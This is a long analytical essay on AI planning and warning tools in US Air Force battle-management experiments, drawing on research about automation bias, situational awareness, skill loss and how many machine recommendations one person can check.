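The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude was more cautious, saying that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this partly as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

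These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because people write bad plans too. At the same error rate, software would produce more bad plans because it produces more plans. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to an algorithm would have raised this above 90%. If people were also right 70% of the time, about one of their three plans would be bad, compared with three of the software's ten. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% of those were invalid, each company would have produced about 1,800 invalid solutions.

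Subtle errors are also harder to catch than absurd ones. Any officer would reject a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but only someone who knows the weapon's sensor and has seen the forecast would notice the problem with the cloud. The official account therefore summarizes the error rate fairly, but it is a poor guide to how much checking the software's users would have to do.

### The 97% in DASH 3

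DASH 3 took place in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British staff. The task was to generate complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an airstrike, but others involved investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The official release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says that people typically took about 19 minutes and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

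The 97% is the score of the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48% is for the people generally. Picking the best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. For example, if seven tools are all 80% reliable and each produces 30 plans, the luckiest will score about 90% on average. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a headquarters that bought one of the other six tools might have got a much less reliable one. The release does not give their scores or identify who judged the plans.

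The human staff were also at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although Ohlund told SIGNAL Media (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*) that the group also included senior people. Because the event was unclassified, the staff had to use approximate performance figures instead of the real ones they knew. They had about 20 pages of new material to learn and often forgot or misremembered it, whereas the best tool's developers had reformatted all of it for their software.

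Staff in a real war will also meet unfamiliar problems and forget what they read the night before, so a program that retains every figure in the briefing is useful. The tools hadn't been in use for years in joint headquarters either. DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can help people working outside their specialty, but it doesn't establish that the software plans better than experienced specialists using their own systems and data.

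A DASH 2 participant's comments suggest that the software helps him most with the options he is least able to check. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He valued software that suggested options he would have missed, but said he wasn't trained to make full use of the other services' systems.

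The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 had involved cloud, and it is unclear from the 97% figure whether the tools had overcome that weakness. However, Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had invented) during DASH 3.

### The time it takes to check

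The comparison between 16 minutes and eight seconds leaves out the work that Claude said people must still do. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each plan. Ten plans then take eight seconds to generate and 20 minutes to check, which is longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans by hand. The officer ends up with ten checked plans and not three, but the time saving has gone. To finish all ten within 16 minutes, the officer would have to check each one in

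(960 − 8) ÷ 10 ≈ 95 seconds.

Five officers could cut the checking time to four minutes by checking two plans each. Alternatively, one officer could stop at the first plan that passes. If 70% of the plans are valid, the officer checks 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 plans on average, which takes about three minutes. But stopping early gives up the wide choice of options that officials describe as the software's other main benefit. The three-minute estimate also assumes that the errors are independent. If the software has ignored cloud cover, every plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon will fail for the same reason, and the officer may have to check all ten.

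Checking 6,000 solutions this way, at two minutes each, would take 200 hours. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their solutions according to the commander's intent, so a battle manager could look at only the first few. This is sensible if the ranking is good, but the battle manager then relies on the software both to build a valid plan and to choose correctly which plans to discard.

### MASH and the July 2026 event

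MASH, the May 2026 event that joined three functions, gives a better idea of the time saved when human work is included. Space Force personnel took part for the first time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before. With the software, the team completed five or six in about the same time.

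That works out at roughly ten minutes per tasking. The improvement is still large, and close to the seven-fold gain the Air Force announced for people and software together in DASH 1. The much higher multiples from DASH 2 measure how quickly software produces options, not how quickly a crew gets through its work. However, Sochia's figure is one officer's account, and his team had a week's practice in between. The event's leaders reported that the number and quality of the courses of action rose in the second week, but the release gives no error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that his team was still analysing the data.

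The Air Force held its next DASH event in July 2026, and U.S. Space Force (2026) published the official account on 8 September. A Space Force officer led the crew. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and set problems with no perfect answer, which should make it harder for software to do well just by remembering the briefing. According to Henley, AFRL's own software measured the crews' work in both the baseline runs and those with the companies' tools, so everyone could see the results immediately. The release contains no speeds or error rates from those runs.

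### Workload, awareness and the missing comparison

Specialists have been collecting data on the people as well as the software. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded workload and teamwork during DASH 2, according to the Department of War. A photograph from 22 July 2026, captioned by Henley, shows specialists analysing operators' workload at the latest event. Elizabeth Frost, who led that event for AFRL, said that a well-designed team of people and software can free an operator's "cognitive resources". She may be right, but the Air Force doesn't seem to have published the figures behind her claim.

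Even a large fall in workload, like results from the SART questionnaire, would not show that the battle managers were better informed. DASH already uses a simulation, so it seems a convenient place to measure awareness directly. The organisers could use SAGAT to ask crews which aircraft were short of fuel or which parts of the plan depended on a satellite link. If crews answered as well with the software as without it, the Air Force would have much stronger evidence for its claims.

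The Air Force designed the series to answer other questions. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that it wanted to learn whether companies could supply useful tools quickly, and whether its Transformational Model worked as a specification for them. The events have been fairly informative about both. Ohlund also described a shift towards people being "on the loop", in which the computer would do all the recommending, prioritising and sequencing and a person would make some final decisions. In the usual terminology, that person is still "in the loop". But someone who takes part only at the end has fewer chances to learn how the situation developed, so awareness would matter more then than it does now.

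The public results also lack a full comparison of people, software and the two together:

| Event | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run, no figures | Three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, accuracy similar to people's | Test run, no separate figures |
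| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | No figures |
| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | No figures | Five or six taskings in about the same time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Baseline runs, no figures | No figures | Test runs, no figures |

The DASH 3 results do not show whether plans become more or less valid overall when a battle manager checks and edits them. If the tool is 97% accurate, the edited plans might be 99% valid because the battle manager catches errors, or 85% valid because the battle manager sometimes replaces a good plan with a worse one.

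### Experiments on people and AI together

Researchers outside the military have often made the full comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

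The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and her co-authors cite a study in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In the same study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro's team suggests that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves.

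The DASH 3 scores are more like the hotel review results than the bird results. This suggests that battle managers working outside their specialty would probably improve on their own 48% by using the best tool, but their edits might lower the tool's 97%. The comparison is inexact because most of the experiments asked people to choose between fixed answers, while drafting a plan is more like creating something. In the fixed-answer tasks, the combination of human and machine scored an average of 0.27 below the better performer. In the creative tasks it scored 0.19 above, although there were few such results and the gain could have been due to chance.

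The experiments also scored only what the researchers chose to measure. An officer might reject a workable strike because it would anger an ally, and researchers testing tactical validity could count that as a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the comparison with people alone is the useful one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Armed forces say they will keep a person in charge of most strike planning, so the gain of 0.64 is an argument for giving staff these tools. But the findings undermine the assumption that a person's approval always makes an accurate tool more accurate.

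Generative AI, which produces text and images, has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) reviewed 420 papers on it, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the two working separately by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual entries may be wrong. The overall result is more credible because it closely matches that of the earlier review, which people carried out by hand.

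Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for the Air Force's division of battle management into separate functions, but the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

Some researchers think the experiments underrate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first review. A typical study gave each participant about 30 cases in a single session and never revealed the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included any conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. When people received both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to outperform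 the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by about 0.31 standard deviations.

None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so another difference between them might explain the results. But if feedback is the cause, the delay before a headquarters learns of its mistakes is a problem. A simulator can supply the answers at once. DASH participants did change their minds during the events. Lt. Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH 3 sceptical and said her trust grew as she saw that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. It would be more useful to know whether she also became better at telling which plans needed the most work.

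### Stating the problem before solving it

In the DASH events, the organisers set the problem and the software looked for ways to solve it. A staff normally begins with mission analysis, reading the orders and intelligence to work out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this step using ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Another model marked each of the models' briefs against a checklist written by planning experts, with 1,257 items in all. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

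The best model got 62% of the items right. About six in ten of the failures on required points were omissions, which an officer could not have found by checking the brief for false statements. Models included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that required a planner's judgement. For example, one scenario concerned an operation to protect Cuban civilians during separate planning for regime change. A good brief had to warn against confusing the two, because doing so would support the enemy's claim that the operation was an invasion.

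The models scored lowest on listing the information the commander still needed (31%) and identifying decisions that would arise later (38%). Both tasks involve looking ahead, the third level of situational awareness. Every brief also contained about three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

No human planners took the test, so the 62% doesn't show that models plan worse than a staff. A rushed staff might well score lower. The marking model's scores agreed with those of a panel of planners about as closely as the planners' scores agreed with one another, but the planners didn't agree very closely, so small differences between models are unreliable. The results still help explain how a tool can reach 97% in DASH 3 without being ready to take over planning, because a course of action can be valid and still solve the wrong problem.

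### A tool used in the war with Iran

The clearest official claim of a benefit in combat is for software that delivers warnings. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to a Senate committee on 12 May 2026. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Conley's staff realised on the first day of Operation Epic Fury that Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger from Iranian defences. Top-secret intelligence could warn their crews, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to lower its classification and send it to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A small team used AI tools to reduce this to two or three seconds, with people on the loop.

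Conley told the senators that the command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. He didn't publish the data, and it is hard to know which aircraft Iran would have shot down without the tool. Crews may have avoided some threats by other means, and American strikes were destroying Iranian air defences over the same period. Iran had still shot down an F-15E and an A-10 by the time he spoke.

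The basic claim is still plausible. A Reaper cruising at about 370 kilometres an hour covers more than 120 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that arrives that late may be useless. The task also suits automation better than planning does, because a false warning usually leads to a detour and the crew still decides where to fly. The more serious risk is that the software might pass on a detail that reveals how the intelligence was obtained, and people on the loop have little chance of stopping a message that takes two seconds to send.

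## How people lose situational awareness when work is automated

The published DASH results do not cover awareness, but psychologists have studied how people lose track of events in automated work since the Second World War, mostly in aviation and power plants. Their experiments suggest that automation can reduce awareness in several ways. For example, an officer may stop looking at the screen, or may look carefully at a screen that leaves out a friendly patrol. These are different problems, and a headquarters needs to know which one it has.

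### Watching instead of doing

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and were asked to press a key whenever it made a rare jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

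The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about automated factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

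Bainbridge thought that taking over from the machine was harder still. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. They built up a working picture made up mainly of predictions and decisions about what to do next. Someone who has only been supervising has much less of this picture when the alarm sounds, and may have to act before they have time to build it. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In a headquarters, for example, software that keeps rerouting lorries around damaged bridges might show normal supply forecasts until it runs out of routes.

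The loss of situational awareness under automation is part of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system (software that applies rules written by specialists) gave participants varying amounts of help, then failed and left them to decide for themselves. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Under full automation, participants still perceived the basic information about as well as before but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. If they were right, keeping people alert isn't enough, because someone can read all the information on a screen and still understand less of it than a person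 who has to use it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a related experiment with weapons. Participants acting as pilots had tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks, and the computer helped only with targeting. Under full automation, it found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the participant controlled the release. People with partial automation responded faster on the monitoring task, although they had more to do. This is indirect evidence about awareness, because the experiment measured speed on a separate task, not knowledge of the targets.

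### Does more automation mean less awareness?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if the machine did more of a given type of work, or went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. For each outcome they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

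| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 |

More automation tends to improve people's routine performance but worsen their performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions if they might have to take over. The advice is plausible, but the −0.90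 seems to rest on just two experiments, because the others did not measure how well people took over.

The results for awareness were also mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. One improvement was in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where participants had better awareness when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because the help freed their attention for the rest of the task. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, so it is unclear whether the effect applies to professionals.

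Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that people lose situational awareness when work is automated. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator, with varying amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Situational awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on the handling of failures did not appear.

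Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve in the plant had failed while the procedure system kept working, so the crews had not faced a failure of the automation. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each condition were too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did fit the trade-off.

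The objection about the valve is sound if the question is what happens when software breaks down. But the valve makes the experiment more relevant to a headquarters in another way, because many surprises come from the enemy while the headquarters' own software is working normally. The operators' ratings of their own awareness are weaker evidence, as such ratings usually are.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) collects several results that did not show the expected loss of awareness or performance. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop episodes but, after specialists examined them, concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The paper also lists six studies of professionals or serving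 military personnel. Five of them measured awareness and none found a loss, including two in which military participants supervised simulated drones. Small studies can miss real losses, so these five null or positive results are weaker evidence than they may seem.

Bad automated advice can mislead professionals too. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested airline pilots with a system that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Accurate information improved their flying, but with inaccurate information they did worse than with no system. The harm was greatest when the system displayed instructions rather than the location of the ice. The study supports the warning about machines that choose actions, but it provides little evidence about awareness in general.

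The trade-off is therefore fairly well established for people who are new to a simple task but uncertain for experts doing complex work. Johnson (2025) overstates the evidence by describing it as clear. Military staff are somewhere in between. A major with twenty years' experience of operations may have used the software for only two weeks, and the Pentagon's push for frequent model updates may keep it unfamiliar. Such a major may still be able to judge what the enemy is likely to do, but be no better than a beginner at recognising when the software is wrong.

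### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias can affect people who are busy and fully alert. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine has not flagged anything. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. A group that had only the gauges to watch did far better than those who had all the tasks and a system whose reliability stayed constant.

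These volunteers' trust was partly sensible, since watching a system that usually works takes time away from other tasks. But after a long run of correct answers, a person has less reason to check the next one, even when it is wrong. A headquarters may therefore be most vulnerable to a classifier's errors after it has worked well for weeks, particularly when the enemy begins using a new kind of camouflage.

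Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied how controllers should supervise several Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that can be redirected in flight, and choose which to send to a new target. The simulated display showed missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for fuel and impact times, and a separate screen for retargeting and messages. When the researchers tested an early decision aid, they found signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily lead to better decisions. The aid was a simple prototype, so the result points to a risk in this kind of task but cannot be used to estimate how often real controllers would make mistakes.

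The Tomahawk tests also showed that a controller can lose awareness without trusting the machine too much. The researchers used instant messages to ask participants questions and measure their workload. Some participants concentrated on the messages and neglected the missiles, which were their main task, and both their performance and their awareness suffered. A researcher who looked only at the missed retargeting decisions might have blamed automation bias instead of distraction by the messages.

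*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on who is likely to follow an AI's advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

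Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, they changed their answers at an estimated rate of 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They expect beginners to distrust AI, people with slight knowledge to rely on it too much, and experts to rely on it about as much as they should.

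The main measure counted switches to both right and wrong advice, so it shows how much the AI influenced people, but only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53%, when guessing between two answers would give 50%. People who do little better than chance have good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. The 16% figure also describes few people, because hardly anyone scored near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

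The participants were members of the public, and trained soldiers would probably identify aircraft better. People who did well in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answers, so soldiers might switch less often too. Participants followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in training. They may have assumed that even an unfinished AI was better than an untrained analyst, which would be a risky assumption.

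Training probably reduces automation bias without removing it. Kahn and colleagues concluded from their aviation case study that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The Patriot crews in Iraq were also trained, but their training taught them to trust the system.

### What filtering leaves out

Filtering can leave even a sceptical and attentive officer with a false picture, because the officer can question a recommendation on the screen but not a report that software has already removed. Aegis has a mild version of this problem, since its crews never see the tracks that the drop-track rules remove.

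Highlighting can have a similar effect even when everything stays visible. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Wickens and Jacob Seagull asked volunteers to search simulated terrain for hidden military targets. Cues on a display helped them find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to overlook an unexpected nuclear device, which mattered more than the other targets. A map that highlights bridging trucks might distract an analyst from the ambulance beside them.

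Matei and Reed (2025) defend filtering in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. They argue that an army works better when units send detailed data up and headquarters sends back only what each unit needs. They cite research in which more information improved decisions up to a point, then made them worse. They also point out that staffs already filter heavily, and that doing it by hand means reconciling spreadsheets while the situation changes.

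Matei and Reed's opening scene supports their case well but also shows the danger. A Ukrainian intelligence captain sees an alert that an armoured column has halted three kilometres away. The software suggests, partly from supply patterns, that the site may be a staging point for artillery. The captain requests a strike without watching the full video, and the strike follows moments later. He has saved valuable time if the software is right, but if it is wrong, he may see nothing on the screen that reveals the error. Matei and Reed accept that automation bias is a valid concern and call for careful integration, but a clean screen makes that bias harder to notice.

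A 2026 white paper on a NATO lessons-learned website, which is not NATO doctrine, puts the share of drone data that a commander sees at 0.006%. That sounds alarming. From 1,000 hours of video, it would be

1,000 × 60 × 0.00006 = 3.6 minutes.

But most drone video shows empty fields, or the same vehicles from several angles. If the bridging trucks appear in three minutes of the 1,000 hours, a commander who watches only 3.6 minutes could see all the footage of them or not know they exist, depending on which 3.6 minutes the commander sees.

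A commander who only reads a report sees a tiny share of the raw data. "Twelve vehicles, probably a bridging company", with a grid reference, takes up about 100 bytes, while an hour of video can easily take up a gigabyte. The report is 0.00001% of the size of the video, yet it may be all the commander needs. Even before anyone automated the work, commanders saw almost none of the raw data because their staff filtered it for them.

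The useful figure would be what share of the facts that could change the decision reached the commander. It is hard to calculate because someone has to search the discarded material and judge what mattered. Human analysts also make mistakes when they filter information, but a commander can ask them what they left out, and they may remember something that seemed odd at the time.

### Skills that fade or never form

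Bainbridge also predicted that operators would gradually lose skills and knowledge. Physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years supervising may perform like a beginner when the automation fails. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might require the greatest investment in training, because people would rarely need to intervene.

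Later research suggests that some skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising failed instruments. A staff officer's work is nearly all mental, which is a reason to expect planning skills to fade faster than the ability to operate a radio.

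More recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. When experienced doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, it appeared within months, among specialists, in the skill that the software had been helping with.

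New officers may never acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose knowledge later generations would not have. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in an experiment on nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, published in 2025. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems, but 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The loss depended on how students used the software, so a lieutenant who asks for finished plans may learn less than one who asks for criticism of a draft.

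### What staff learn by doing the work

Even a highly skilled officer needs current knowledge of the battle, and staff gain much of it from routine work. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a 2024 paper by Kaleb McDowell and colleagues at two US Army organisations, argues that headquarters procedures developed features that help people under stress understand a situation together. It lists repetition, communication in several forms, group work on ideas, and restating concepts, and warns that many attempts to introduce new technology replace these features.

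In the river case, an intelligence analyst might tell the operations cell that the folded sections on the trucks are parts of a bridge. A planner asks where the enemy would build it. The analyst looks at the riverbank again and notices that only one site has a road on the far side. The planner tells the commander, who asks whether tanks could use the road. By the time they have an answer, three people know where the enemy will probably cross, why they think so, and what would change their minds. An automated chain might pass on the label "bridging company, 92%" and the same grid reference in a second. The plan could be identical, but nobody would know enough to adapt it if the trucks drove past the expected site.

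Research on memory makes this mechanism plausible. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf found that people remembered words better if they had produced them from a clue than if they had read them. Writing with a language model may weaken memory in a similar way. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that 15 of 18 people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from it shortly afterwards, compared with two of 18 who used a search engine and two of 18 who used no tools. The groups were small, and a commander doesn't need to recite an order. But an officer who can't remember what a plan contains will struggle to notice when events no longer match it.

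McDowell and his colleagues offer no experiment to support their claim about staff procedures, and they don't conclude that headquarters should keep working as they do now. They expect an interactive planning tool to build common understanding quickly, because commanders and staff could change an option and immediately see its estimated effects. People would still do a good deal of thinking in this version of automated planning. In one imagined scene, a sergeant learns to analyse plans by working in the intelligence, fires and supply cells and questioning the software in each.

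In another scene, a major under attack chooses between two machine-generated plans, then watches a "unity of effort meter" to see whether other units are following the same one. A meter like this could show that everyone had adopted the same plan, but not that they understood its purpose or that the plan was right. Some staff work, such as retyping coordinates, teaches an analyst very little about the battle, and automating it could leave more time to look at the riverbank. More is lost when automation removes the conversation in which the analyst explains what is there.

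### Automation momentum

The white paper with the 0.006% figure also uses the term "automation momentum", which suits a connected workflow that becomes harder to stop with each step it completes. For example, by the time a recommendation reaches the commander at the river, the software may already have reserved the rockets, moved the patrol, cleared the airspace and sent a drone to record the damage. Approval then takes one click, while refusal requires the commander to give a reason and the staff to undo all four actions. The commander may also read the preparations as evidence that the target is sound, because they look like the work of people who have already examined it.

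Military plans could gain this kind of momentum before computers existed. Before the Allied airborne landings at Arnhem in September 1944, the intelligence officer Brian Urquhart warned that there were German tanks near the landing zones and obtained photographs of some. His superiors went ahead with the operation and sent him on sick leave. The pressure to proceed came from the many people who had worked on the plan and wanted it to succeed.

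Automation could weaken or strengthen this momentum. Software that can produce another plan in seconds ought to make people less attached to the first one, and rejecting a machine's plan hurts nobody's pride. But fewer people handle an automated plan before it reaches the commander, so there may be nobody like Urquhart to object, and less time to listen if someone does. Momentum overlaps with automation bias, but researchers could test for it separately by giving two groups of officers the same faulty recommendation to strike and the same evidence, with preparations already complete for one group and not yet begun for the other. If momentum is a real effect, the first group should approve the strike more often.

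## How many machine recommendations one person can check

Even an alert and sceptical officer needs time to check a recommendation, and software can now produce recommendations much faster than people can read them. Robotics researchers asked a similar question about how many robots one operator could run, and their arithmetic applies fairly well to a headquarters.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Fan-out (FO) is

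FO = NT ÷ IT + 1.

If a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new area, and the operator takes 20 seconds to assign one, fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. The operator can assign areas to six other drones while the first one searches, and the "+ 1" counts that first drone.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction time increases with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember more about what each one is doing. They also pointed out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, which doesn't help if the aim is to arrive quickly.

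The formula also assumes that every drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

With 20 seconds of waiting time (WT), the operator in the example can run only 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4 drones. Part of WT comes from queueing, because the operator knows that a drone needs help but is busy with another. The rest comes from lost situational awareness, because the operator hasn't noticed that the drone needs help.

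Cummings and Mitchell measured how long simulated drones waited for help because their operator had not noticed a problem (lost awareness) or was too busy to deal with it (queueing). The 12 participants, most of them officer cadets or serving military personnel, each supervised four drones attacking air defences and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness if a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing else. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing.

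Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software helped. One version forecast busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, and the predicted fan-out still fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The equation also gives an upper limit on the number of drones, not a forecast of how many someone will manage well.

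*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the largest useful team was always at least as big as the basic fan-out estimate, and that simulated robots surveyed an area much faster if the operator didn't serve them in order of arrival. The two conclusions are compatible if waiting does little harm. A survey robot that sits idle for a minute loses only that minute, so adding another robot can still be worthwhile, but a drone that waits that long within range of an air-defence missile may be destroyed. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, have since proposed a model that they found more accurate than those built on neglect time, so the simple formula is best kept for rough estimates.

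### Approvals as a queue

A reviewer who approves recommendations one at a time is like a clerk at a counter. Let λ be the average number of items that arrive in an hour, and μ the number that the reviewer could check in an hour of uninterrupted work. In the simplest model with random arrivals, the average time from an item's arrival to the reviewer's decision (W) is

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

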